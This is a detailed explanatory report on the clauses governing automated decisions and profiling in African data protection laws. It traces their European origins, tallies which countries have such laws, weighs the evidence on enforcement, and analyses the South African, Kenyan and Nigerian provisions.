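# Automated Decisions under African Data Protection Laws: The Rules and Their Enforcement

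## Automated decisions and data protection law in Africa

Data protection laws govern what companies and public bodies may do with information about people. About 45 African countries now have such a law, and many of these laws include a provision on decisions that software makes about a person with little or no human involvement, such as refusing a loan. Legislators took much of the wording from European models. It is harder to find out how far these provisions are enforced than what they say.

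### The basic terms

An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software makes with no human involvement, or only nominal involvement. For example, a phone app might reject a loan request before any employee has seen it. If an employee clicks "confirm" on every refusal the software proposes, the decision is still automated, because the employee's part is nominal. Most laws cover only *solely automated* decisions, meaning those in which no human played a meaningful part, and much legal argument concerns how much a person has to do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

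*Profiling* is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The loan app profiles an applicant when it uses her past repayments to estimate how likely she is to repay the next loan. Profiling and automated decisions often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If a bank officer looks at a computed score and then makes up her own mind, the applicant has been profiled but the decision is not automated. A system that stops a benefit because a form came in a day late makes an automated decision without evaluating or predicting anything about the person.

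The *controller* (in South African law, the "responsible party") is the body that decides why and how personal data are used. In the loan example, it is the lender. The *regulator* is the public authority that supervises a data protection law, such as Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. An *automated-decision clause* is a provision of a data protection law that limits automated decisions or gives people rights against them. For example, it may let a refused applicant ask the lender to have a person review the refusal. The best-known such clause is Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018.

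### How a data protection law works

A data protection law puts duties on controllers, gives rights to individuals and sets up a regulator to hear complaints. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) compares two such laws, Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 and Nigeria's of 2023. A controller needs a lawful ground for using someone's data. Both Acts rely heavily on consent, which in Kenya must be "express, explicit, unequivocal, free, specific, and informed". Controllers must also secure the data, keep records of what they do with it, report breaches and arrange safeguards before sending data abroad. The Kenyan Act binds both public and private bodies, but it exempts purely household uses and makes exceptions for national security, the public interest and court orders.

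Individuals can typically ask to see the data a controller holds about them, have mistakes corrected and object to some uses. The clause on automated decisions is often listed among these rights. A person whose request is refused or ignored can complain to the regulator, which may investigate, inspect the controller's safeguards, order a correction through an *enforcement notice* or impose a fine. Kenya's government issued separate regulations in 2021 on how complaints are handled.

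Some countries also require *prior authorisation*, which means the controller must get the regulator's approval before processing starts. The Democratic Republic of Congo requires it for large-scale profiling, among other things, according to the *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)* from Tech Hive Advisory, a consultancy that follows African privacy law.

Where no such approval is needed, much depends on individuals starting the process, and they may not know that they can. Juma and Faturoti write that many citizens in Kenya and Nigeria do not know their data protection rights or what redress is available. They also doubt that consent can be "informed" where people have little experience of digital services, which weakens a system that relies on consent.

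### Where software makes the decisions

Four uses matter most here:

- **Credit.** A *digital lender* grants small loans through a phone, usually on an automated credit score. In spring 2026 Nigeria's regulator announced an investigation of digital loan operators over alleged violations of data protection law, as Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* records.
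- **Identity checks.** Financial institutions use AI to verify who a customer is, to monitor transactions and to profile risk, according to the payments company Yellow Card, whose survey TechTrendsKE's *45 African Countries Have Enacted Data Protection Legislation, Yellow Card Report* (2026) summarised.
- **Hiring.** An employer can have software rank job applications, or discard some of them, before a recruiter opens any.
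- **Public benefits.** An agency can compute a poverty score for each household and pay only those below a cut-off.

Data protection law matters more in these areas than it might elsewhere, because few African states have a statute on AI. Governments in Angola, Mauritius, Kenya, Nigeria, Seychelles, South Africa and Botswana are revising their data protection laws to deal with AI-driven decisions and related matters, according to TechCabal's *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor* (2026). Angola's proposals go furthest among the examples highlighted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*. They would restrict data scraping and require organisations involved in AI systems to adopt practices that prevent discrimination. But Mercy King'Ori, who leads the Forum's Africa work, told TechCabal that current data protection laws do not cover every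 aspect of digital governance.

### How many countries have a law

Data protection laws have spread quickly across Africa in recent years. According to *Ascent of artificial intelligence in Africa*, at least eight African countries adopted data protection rules between 2018 and 2020, after the GDPR came into force: Algeria, Botswana, Nigeria, Uganda, Kenya, the Republic of Congo, Togo and Egypt. By January 2024, Juma and Faturoti counted laws in 36 of the African Union's 55 member states, or 65%. Ethiopia, Namibia and Malawi had draft bills, and the other 16 countries had made no legislative progress. Laws were in place in 75% of French-speaking countries and 73% of southern African countries.

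By early 2026, about 45 African countries had data protection laws, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)*. That count followed the adoption of a law by Burundi's National Assembly on 15 January 2026. *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (Raji, 2026), a conference talk by a doctoral researcher at the University of Illinois, gives a total for the end of 2025. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, keeps a running map, *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026). TechTrendsKE's *39 African Nations Enact Data Laws, 34 Form Regulators* reports on an earlier Yellow Card survey covering 2024.

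| Date of count | Countries with a law | Working regulators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 36 of 55 | not given | Juma and Faturoti |
| Survey looking back on 2024 | 39 of 55 | 34 | Yellow Card, in TechTrendsKE |
| December 2025 | about 44 of 55 | not given | Raji |
| January 2026 | about 45 | not given | Tech Hive Advisory |
| April 2026 | 44 of 54 | 37 | CIPIT |
| 2026 survey | 45 | 39 | Yellow Card, in TechTrendsKE |

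All of these predate Liberia's law. In August 2026 Liberia's telecommunications minister announced that President Joseph Boakai had signed a Data Protection Act (allAfrica, *Liberia*, 2026). Adding Liberia to the 45 gives about 46, though this figure doesn't come from a new survey. Sierra Leone could be next. Its parliament still had a bill before it on 25 November 2026, when media and civil society groups asked legislators to reconsider the bill (Sesay, *Media, Civil Society Groups Urge Parliament to Reject Data Protection*, 2026). *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa* (Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, 2026), published the same day, mapped the whole continent and called progress "uneven".

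Careful counts of African data protection laws made in the same month can differ, partly because a law can be counted from different stages of its passage. Tech Hive Advisory counted Burundi from the vote in the National Assembly, while the news from Liberia was of a president's signature. For the Gambia, Tech Hive Advisory's update for September and October 2025 dates the parliamentary vote to 29 September 2025, whereas Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026) dates the law's enactment to November. A count made that October could reasonably have included or excluded the Gambia. Publication delays also contribute to the differences. *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws* (Raji, Wilder and colleagues, 2025) put the total at about 38, and by the end of the same year Raji's own figure was about 44.

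Sources also disagree about what counts as a data protection law. Nigeria is on the list of countries that acted in 2018–2020 because a government agency issued a data protection regulation in 2019, but Juma and Faturoti call that regulation "a mere guideline" and treat the 2023 Act as the country's first comprehensive law. Djibouti and the Democratic Republic of Congo each put their data rules in a broader digital code. In a January 2026 statement reported in Techeconomy's *Paradigm Initiative Calls Out African Countries Yet to Enact Data Protection Laws* (2026), the campaign group Paradigm Initiative accepts Djibouti's code but lists the Democratic Republic of Congo among the countries that lack "robust" legislation.

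The Congolese code may account for much of the difference between 44 and 45. Paradigm Initiative named eleven states or territories without an adequate law, which leaves 44 of 55, or 45 if the Congolese code is counted. Nobody has confirmed this explanation. The total number of countries also varies. CIPIT counts 54 African Union members, while most others count 55, and the missing one is probably the Sahrawi Republic in Western Sahara. CIPIT also lists only seven countries with no general law, so three of its 54 are counted neither as having one nor as lacking one.

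About four-fifths of African states have a data protection law, up from about two-thirds at the start of 2024.

### What the evidence can and cannot establish

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether automated-decision clauses protect anyone, and it is easy to ask too much of each.

For their 2025 article, Raji and colleagues coded the enforcement mechanisms in the English-language laws of 20 countries. Studying statutes this way can establish that a regulator has the power to order an audit or impose a fine, and it lets readers compare countries on equal terms. But it can't establish whether the regulator has ever used that power, or even whether the regulator exists. Comoros has had a data protection law since 2021, but its government had still not set up the authority when Tech Hive Advisory's update for May and June 2025 described enforcement there as "theoretical". Luther Mafalleh made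 the same point about his own country's new Act in allAfrica's *Liberia Has a Data Protection Law. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), writing that institutions find it easy to ignore a right on paper.

Legal scholars interpret the clauses, for example on whether an employee's click counts as human involvement. Where courts have not ruled, these interpretations may be the only guidance, but they are not binding, and a regulator or judge may disagree.

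**Data on regulators**, such as their budgets, staff and caseloads, help to explain what a regulator could do but are weaker evidence of what it does. The categories are also loosely defined, and the two 2026 surveys put the number of working regulators at 37 and 39. The higher number comes from Yellow Card, which has a commercial reason to stress how active regulators are because it markets its platform as a way to deal with 45 separate legal regimes. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Tech Hive Advisory reported that Niger's government approved a decree in mid-2026 that dissolved its regulator and gave the work to two ministries.

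Regulators' decisions and prosecutions are the most direct evidence of enforcement, but a single case shows only what one authority did once. In July 2025 Uganda obtained its first criminal conviction over personal data, and a director of a digital lender went to prison, according to WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026). The case shows that data protection law can reach a digital lender, but the offence was using personal data without consent, so the conviction did not test any limit on automated credit scoring. Large totals also need careful interpretation. Kenya's regulator issued more than 110 decisions in 2025, according to a Tech Hive Advisory digest from early 2026, but the digest's examples concern matters such as a school that used children's data commercially and another that published a pupil's examination results in a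 newspaper.

A lack of published decisions is even harder to interpret. A wrongful automated refusal leads to a published decision only if the applicant realises that software refused her, learns that the law gives her some recourse, and complains, and the regulator then rules and publishes the ruling. If, for illustration, one case in ten got through each of these four steps, ten thousand wrongful refusals would lead to one published decision. A lack of decisions therefore does not prove that there are breaches, but it does not prove that there are none either, especially in countries where many people do not know their rights.

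**Court judgments** carry more authority than anything a regulator publishes, because a judge can settle what a clause means. But judges decide only the questions before them, so a judgment about an automated process may not interpret the automated-decision clause. Early in 2026, Tech Hive Advisory reported that a Nigerian High Court had ordered a commercial bank to pay ₦2.3 million for violating a customer's privacy through an automated loan-recovery process. According to that report, the bank was at fault because it had not properly verified the customer's data.

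**Studies of systems in use** draw on interviews, surveys or tests of an app, and are the only one of the six that can reach people who never complained to anyone. They tend to cover one product or a few dozen borrowers at one point in time, and researchers seldom see the software or the lender's files. A borrower can report that the app refused her in seconds, but she usually cannot tell whether an employee took part in the decision, and her protection under most of the clauses depends on that.

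## Where the clauses come from

Many of the newer African laws have automated-decision clauses that are roughly copies of Article 22 of the GDPR. Commentators often describe African clauses in general this way, but Senegal (2008), Angola (2011), Ghana (2012) and South Africa (2013) passed their laws before the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and their legislators worked mostly from older European texts. The choice of model still matters because some models put a duty on the controller from the start, while others apply only once the individual acts.

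### The French law of 1978

In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government wanted to link all the data it held on each citizen through a single identifier. The scandal over the project, known as SAFARI, led to a data protection law. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the rule on automated decisions through its drafts. The government's 1976 bill covered only courts and public administration, and parliament extended it to private bodies.

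The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), treats courts more strictly than everyone else. Under Article 2, automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality may not be the *sole* basis for an administrative or private decision that involves judging that person's behaviour. The rule for court decisions omits the word "sole", and Djeffal takes this to mean that judges could not even use such software as an aid.

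Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when others relied on the results against them. A right to some kind of explanation is therefore as old as the limit on automated decisions.

The legislators were mostly thinking about the future. Djeffal quotes the parliamentary report's concern about "crime coefficients" in the United States and about a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The report also conceded that human decisions might be "fallible".

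### The 1995 Directive and the British variant

The European Commission's first draft of a data protection directive, in 1990, kept the French sentence on administrative and private decisions almost unchanged and included no exceptions. But it turned the ban into a right that member states must grant to individuals. The European Parliament then asked for exceptions, including one for consent. The Commission's 1992 revision left out consent but allowed automated decisions in two situations, both of which remained in the final Directive.

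Article 15 of the 1995 Directive applied to decisions that had legal effects for a person or significantly affected him, and that were based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to him", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Member states could permit such decisions in connection with a contract if the person got what he had asked for or had safeguards, such as a chance to put his point of view. They could also permit them through a law that contained safeguards.

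A directive takes effect through national laws, and the United Kingdom's was distinctive. Section 12 of its *Data Protection Act 1998* lets an individual send a controller a written notice requiring it not to make decisions that significantly affect him solely by automated means. If he has sent no notice, the controller may make such a decision, but must tell him as soon as reasonably practicable that it was solely automated. He then has 21 days to demand in writing that the controller reconsider the decision or make a new one some other way. The controller has another 21 days to reply with the steps it intends to take.

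The British section also exempts decisions on whether to enter into a contract if the controller has taken steps to protect the person's interests. The Act's example of such a step is allowing the person to make representations. On this wording, a lender that lets refused applicants write in could avoid the notice procedure altogether.

### Article 22, part by part

Article 22 opens by protecting people from decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". The words "including profiling" replaced the Directive's condition that the software had to be evaluating something about the person. Profiling is now only one example of what the software might be doing, so a system that stops a benefit because a form arrived a day late can fall within the rule. Djeffal reports that some German commentators still read the old condition into Article 22, while others answer that its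 drafters plainly left it out.

The word "solely" gives a controller the most room to avoid the rule. Commentators mostly agree that a purely formal human step should not count as human involvement, but they propose different tests for what should. Some ask whether the employee was qualified and competent to decide, while others ask whether the employee actually influenced the result. In 2014 the European Parliament tried to close this gap by covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text dropped "predominantly".

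The decision must also have either a legal effect, such as ending a person's entitlement to a benefit, or one that "similarly significantly affects" the person. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Commentators disagree on whether a favourable decision can qualify.

The GDPR makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that supplies safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Directive had no general exception for consent. The Commission added one to its 2012 draft of the GDPR, and it remained in the final text.

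A controller that relies on contract or consent must offer at least three safeguards: human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. Djeffal stresses the words "at least". On this reading, the list is a minimum, and the controller must take whatever measures are needed to design the whole system around the rights it might affect.

A decision under any of the three exceptions may not use sensitive data, such as information on health, ethnicity or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Even then, the controller needs suitable safeguards.

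The duty to explain is in Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR. A controller that makes decisions of this kind must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Recital 71, which the consultancy DATUREX GmbH reprints, also mentions a right to an explanation of the particular decision. But a recital guides interpretation and does not create a right by itself, and scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a "right to explanation".

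They also argued over whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that someone has to invoke. Djeffal explains that if the rule applies only when individuals invoke it, action against a controller becomes much less likely, and controllers may be tempted to break the rule, hoping that nobody will invoke it. That risk is greater where many people do not know their rights, as Juma and Faturoti found in Kenya and Nigeria.

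### Testing the claim that African clauses copy Article 22

A law's date can at most rule out Article 22 as its model. The wording is a better guide to which European text the law follows, because each text has phrases or features that the others lack.

| Wording or device | European source | African texts that have it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, stricter rule for court decisions | French law of 1978 | Senegal 2008, Morocco 2009 |
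| Processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" | 1995 Directive, Article 15 | Malabo Convention 2014 |
| Written notice from the individual | UK Act of 1998, section 12 | Ghana 2012, Uganda 2019 |
| "Including profiling" | GDPR, Article 22 | Mauritius 2017, Kenya 2019, Nigeria 2023 |

A law's date alone can mislead about where its clauses come from. Uganda's parliament legislated after the GDPR took effect, but it chose the British notice procedure, which the UK had repealed the year before.

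Section 71 of South Africa's 2013 Act lists aspects of a person that software might profile, including location, health and personal preferences. These three are absent from the Directive's list but appear, in the same order, in the Commission's 2012 draft of what became Article 22. The most likely explanation is that the South African drafters had seen the EU proposal. If so, an early form of Article 22 reached Africa before 2016.

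Some clauses combine models. Kenya's has the GDPR's "including profiling", but its duty to notify the person and its right to ask for reconsideration go back to the British Act. Senegal's drafters probably copied French law as it stood after France had implemented the Directive. Djeffal groups Senegal's clause with Morocco's among the laws that follow the original French ban, and Senegal's separate rule for courts supports this. But the Senegalese text also refers to processing intended to evaluate aspects of someone's personality, a phrase that is absent from the 1978 French law but appears in the later version, as quoted in a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale. Senegal also allows for decisions made in connection with a contract, much as the Directive does.

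Shared wording can't show how a phrase reached a particular law. The Directive's language could have reached an African parliament directly, through a former colonial power's national law or through a neighbour's statute. Angola's law, for instance, is closer to Portugal's law implementing the Directive than to any EU text. Shared wording also doesn't establish that a local judge will give a phrase the meaning it has in Europe.

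Some countries did not copy a rule on automated decisions. In 2020, Djeffal compared the non-EU members of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty and found that Tunisia's 2004 law had no such rule, while Mauritius had aligned its rule with Article 22.

### Three treaties

Regional treaties are another possible route, and they bind fewer African states than their names might suggest.

The oldest African regional instrument is the Supplementary Act on personal data protection, which the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) adopted in 2010. Its Article 35 follows the French pattern, with one rule for court decisions and another for all other decisions with legal effects. The Act binds ECOWAS members. There were fifteen until Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left in January 2025, and the remaining twelve include Nigeria, Ghana, Senegal and Liberia. Members' clauses still differ,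 as the table shows. Ghana, for example, passed its law two years after the Act but used the British model.

Article 14(5) of the African Union's Malabo Convention, on cyber security and personal data protection, covers automated decisions. It repeats the Directive's core wording but none of its exceptions, so on its face it bars a solely automated loan decision even if the applicant wants one. It is also oddly placed in an article headed as a set of principles for sensitive data, although nothing in the paragraph limits it to such data.

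AU leaders adopted the Convention in 2014, but it entered into force only in June 2023, after a fifteenth state had ratified it. It binds only the states that ratify it. The first fifteen included Angola, Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia, but not Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa. A state that has ratified must still make its national law match the Convention, and a borrower who is refused a loan would normally need to rely on that national law.

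Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, is open to states outside Europe, and Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia have joined. The 1981 text does not mention automated decisions, but the modernised version, Convention 108+, does. Its Article 9(1)(a) gives a person the right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is weaker than Article 22 of the GDPR, because a controller can comply by considering the person's views, without having an employee remake the decision. Article 9 also gives a right to learn the reasoning behind the processing. The amending protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect and was still short of them in mid-2025. Until it takes effect, joining Convention 108 imposes no duty on automated decisions.

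### Two European rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has since settled some of the arguments about Article 22 in two cases that each began with a credit check.

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A woman who was refused a loan after a lender consulted her score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant, perform or end a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the scoring company would escape Article 22 by not making the decision and the lender would be unable to explain a calculation it had never seen.

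The ruling bears on several old disputes at once. De Cooman, whose article reviews the scholarship in light of the case, counts four:

- whether Article 22 is a ban or a right to object
- what counts as the decision when profiling has several stages
- whether nominal human control is enough
- whether there is a right to an explanation

On the first, the Court called Article 22(1) a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. On the second, it gave the answer about scores. The Court did not define how much human involvement takes a decision outside the rule, although "draws strongly" suggests that the rule still covers the company that produced a score if a loan officer almost always follows it.

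The question of explanation came up again in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her credit standing as inadequate. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell a person how far different data about her would have changed the result, for example that the same application would have succeeded with a longer record of repayments.

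If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Djeffal had argued in 2020 against a uniform duty to explain decisions, reasoning that a system for detecting tax fraud would stop working if its explanations showed people how to avoid detection. The Court's answer partly accommodates that concern, but the company can no longer decide alone what to withhold.

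Neither judgment binds a court in Africa. A Kenyan or Nigerian judge may treat them as persuasive, but the case for doing so is strongest where the national clause uses the same words as Article 22 and much weaker where it doesn't. Ghana's clause, for instance, gives individuals a right to send a notice, and no European ruling can turn that right into a ban that applies without one. The explanation ruling is also relevant only where national law has a counterpart to the GDPR's duty to disclose the logic behind a decision.

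### The models have changed since

Several African governments are revising their data protection laws, and the European texts they might consult have changed since their predecessors copied them. The UK replaced its 1998 Act with the GDPR's rules in 2018 and has since moved away from those too. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, an online guide to the legislation, says that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in British law. The new articles come from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose data protection provisions are all in force, according to the UK regulator's guidance, *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* (ICO).

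The new articles let a British lender rely on most of the ordinary lawful grounds for using data when software makes its decisions, where it previously needed one of three exceptions. The lender must inform the applicant and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", an idea that EU lawyers have to read into the word "solely".

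The European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 of the GDPR on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, both describe the proposal on automated decisions as a move away from a general ban.

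That description fits the new opening words, which state when such decisions are allowed, but it overstates the change in substance. A controller would still need one of the same three grounds. The more important change is that a lender, for example, could call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if an employee could have made it. This would remove one of the better arguments against automated lending under the present text.

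Member states resisted, and a compromise text that circulated among them in February 2026 appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Their governments agreed a negotiating position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, Rudl reported on the German news site netzpolitik.org (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes how the position would treat the definition of personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22.

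On 23 November, Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that talks between the EU institutions had not begun because the European Parliament had yet to settle its own position. The justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, hoped Parliament would do so in the first quarter of 2027. Kai Zenner, an adviser to one of its members, expected negotiations within Parliament to run past February. For now, the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains EU law.

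## Clauses that bar the decision: South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and others

A *prohibition clause* bars an automated decision unless an exception applies, even if the person concerned has not objected. South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria all have such clauses. A lender in any of these countries therefore needs an exception before it lets software refuse a loan on its own. The three laws differ mainly in which exceptions they allow and what the lender must then do for the applicant.

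South Africa's clause has the plainest wording, stating that a person "may not be subject to" such a decision. The Kenyan and Nigerian clauses give people a "right not to be subject to" one. The EU's Court of Justice read the same phrase in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, and Kenya's regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, appears to agree. Its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instructs controllers to ensure that software alone does not make decisions with significant effects, whether or not anyone objects.

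### South Africa

Section 71 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* applies to a decision that has legal consequences for a person or affects the person "to a substantial degree". It applies only if the decision rests solely on automated processing "intended to provide a profile" of the person. The section gives performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability, location, health, personal preferences and conduct as examples of what a profile might cover.

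Section 71's profile condition excludes some decisions that the Kenyan and Nigerian clauses cover. For example, the section probably does not apply if a lender's app rejects everyone whose identity number fails a format check, because the check does not evaluate the person. It does apply if the app rejects people because of how they repaid earlier loans.

The South African section also protects companies. Its first subsection refers to "him, her or it", so a small business refused credit by software can rely on it. The subsection on explanations refers only to "him or her", which may be a drafting slip. Kenya's law protects only natural persons.

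A responsible party may let software decide "in connection with the conclusion or execution of a contract" if the person gets what she asked for, or if the responsible party has taken appropriate measures to protect her legitimate interests. A lender therefore has nothing more to do under this section if it approves a loan, but it must have those measures in place if it refuses. It probably also needs them if an applicant asks for 5,000 rand and the software offers 2,000, because she has not got what she asked for.

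The words "in connection with" make this exception easier to use than the Kenyan and Nigerian ones, which cover only decisions that are *necessary* for a contract. A South African lender does not have to argue that it needed software to make the decision.

The measures must give the person a chance to make representations about the decision. They must also require the responsible party to give her "sufficient information about the underlying logic" of the processing to make those representations. This standard is useful because it ties the amount of information to what she needs to make her case. For example, a credit applicant who learns that a debt recorded as unpaid put her score below the cut-off can show that she paid it, which she would not know to do if she were told only that she had failed the assessment.

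Section 71 does not expressly require human review. The responsible party has to let the person make representations, but it has no stated duty to answer them, change the decision or even have an employee read them. A regulator might well accept the argument that representations nobody reads do not protect the person's legitimate interests.

The bar also does not apply where a law or a code of conduct governs the decision and specifies appropriate measures. The regulator issues codes on its own initiative or at the request of an industry body, and a code binds every organisation in the class it covers. Only the contract exception requires an organisation to let people make representations and to give them information about the decision's logic. A code can set different safeguards, so a borrower's protection then depends on what the regulator accepted.

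Codes matter particularly in credit. Organisations that process information for credit reporting normally need the regulator's prior authorisation, but not once a code is in force for the sector. A code can also set up its own complaints procedure with an independent adjudicator. The regulator may then decline to act for someone who has not used that procedure, so a person refused credit may have to go to the adjudicator first.

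Consent does not lift the bar. Section 11 lists consent among the ordinary grounds for using personal information, but section 71 does not list it as an exception. The omission looks deliberate, because sections 69 (direct marketing) and 72 (sending information abroad) both mention consent expressly. So an employer cannot let software reject job applicants just because they ticked a consent box. It would have to rely on the contract exception and offer rejected applicants an explanation and a chance to respond.

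A person may still not find out that software made the decision. Section 71 contains no separate duty to tell her, and section 18, which lists what a responsible party must disclose when it collects information, does not mention automated decisions. A lender that complies with the contract exception can hardly explain its software's logic without revealing that it used software, but if the lender ignores section 71, the applicant may see only a refusal. Section 14 helps somewhat, because a responsible party that used a record to make a decision about someone must generally keep it long enough for that person to request access.

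The Act does not apply to the Cabinet, provincial executive councils or the judicial functions of courts. It also excludes processing by or on behalf of public bodies for national security, defence, public safety or the fight against crime, but only to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards. The Act has no general exclusion for an agency that decides who qualifies for a social grant.

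### Kenya

Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* covers any solely automated decision that has legal effects for a person or significantly affects her, whether or not it involves profiling. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with her, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or she has consented.

Digital lenders will find the consent exception hard to use. Under regulation 4 of Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022), consent is not freely given if the controller presents it as a non-negotiable part of its terms, or if the person cannot refuse without detriment. An app that lends only to people who accept automated scoring is likely to fail on both grounds. Guidance from the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner also rejects consent as a basis if people have to give it to get a service.

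Most private lenders will therefore need the contract exception. According to the guidance, a lender may rely on contract as the lawful ground for processing an applicant's financial data. The lender must still show separately that it was necessary for software to decide alone.

Kenya's most distinctive rule requires anyone who makes a significant decision solely by software to then notify the person affected in writing "as soon as reasonably practicable". The duty applies to data controllers and to the processors that handle data on their behalf, even where a contract, a law or consent permits the decision.

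The person may then ask the controller either to reconsider or to take a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing. The second option is better for her because only it clearly brings in a human. A controller asked to reconsider might run the same data through the same software again. The controller must consider her request and any relevant information she sends, comply with the request, and tell her in writing what steps it took and the outcome. It can comply and still refuse the loan, since an employee who looks at the application afresh may also reject it.

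None of these steps has a deadline in days, unlike those in the British Act of 1998. The controller must respond "within a reasonable period of time", and the person may make her request "after a reasonable period" from the notice. Read literally, "after" would make her wait before asking, which is almost certainly not the intention.

The General Regulations set deadlines for other requests but not for reconsidering an automated decision. A controller has seven days to give someone access to her data, 14 days to deal with a request for correction or erasure or an objection to processing, and 30 days to transfer her data elsewhere. The regulations also supply a form for each of these requests, but none for reconsideration. A refused applicant may have no fixed time limit to rely on until she complains to the regulator, which must conclude a complaint within 90 days.

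Regulation 22 adds duties that the Act does not spell out. A controller that uses software to make decisions about people must tell them so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences. It must also ensure that they can obtain human intervention and express their point of view. If the software profiles people to decide who gets a service, the controller must also complete an *impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks, before processing starts.

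The same regulation requires the controller to prevent errors, use appropriate statistical procedures and process data in a way that "eliminates discriminatory effects and bias". A credit-scoring model probably cannot meet that last requirement if it is taken literally. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner gives a more achievable example in its guidance, in which an imaginary digital lender tests whether its model disadvantages any group of applicants without justification.

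The regulation and the guidance also define automated decisions differently. Regulation 22 covers decisions made "without any human involvement", while the guidance refers to decisions without any *meaningful* human involvement. If an employee routinely clicks "confirm", the decision falls outside the regulation's definition but still within the guidance's. The regulation has the force of law, whereas the guidance sets out the regulator's view. But the regulation's definition applies only within regulation 22. A lender could therefore avoid the duty to explain its software's logic and still have to send notices and reconsider decisions under section 35, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

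The guidance is stricter than the Act in one respect. It describes an insurer whose software declines claims that look fraudulent. Before giving a final decision, the insurer must tell the claimant about the software, explain the main factors and have a qualified person re-examine the claim. Section 35 provides for review only after the decision, when the person asks for it. The guidance also describes a public hospital whose software ranks patients for specialised treatment and automatically defers those with low priority. The regulator treats this as a violation because the hospital does not tell patients about the software, show them the data and reasoning, or offer human review.

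The insurer and the hospital in these examples could both try to claim an exemption under Kenya's law. The Act exempts processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest, and the General Regulations define the public interest broadly. It includes taking appropriate action over "suspected unlawful activity or serious misconduct" and collecting health information to provide a health service. The regulator evidently reads the exemptions more narrowly, and the word "necessary" in the Act supports that reading.

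Processing by national security organs within their mandate counts as processing for national security. Other controllers can apply to the Cabinet Secretary for a certificate of exemption on the same ground. Certain civil registration bodies are exempt from the General Regulations, including regulation 22, but this exemption does not extend to section 35.

### Nigeria

Section 37 of Nigeria's *Data Protection Act* (2023) is the closest of the three to Article 22. It covers solely automated decisions with "legal or similar significant effects" and has the same three exceptions as Kenya's. Nigeria is less strict about consent that a company demands as a condition of service. An assessment of whether consent was freely given must consider whether the contract was conditional on consent to processing it did not need, but such a condition does not by itself prove that the consent was not free.

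Under section 37 of Nigeria's law, the controller must protect the person's interests with suitable measures, including rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The GDPR attaches these three rights only to decisions based on contract or consent. The Nigerian subsection has no such limit, so a public agency apparently has to offer human intervention even when a statute authorises its automated decisions. But section 37 does not require the controller to tell anyone that software made the decision, and it sets no procedure or time limit for the human review.

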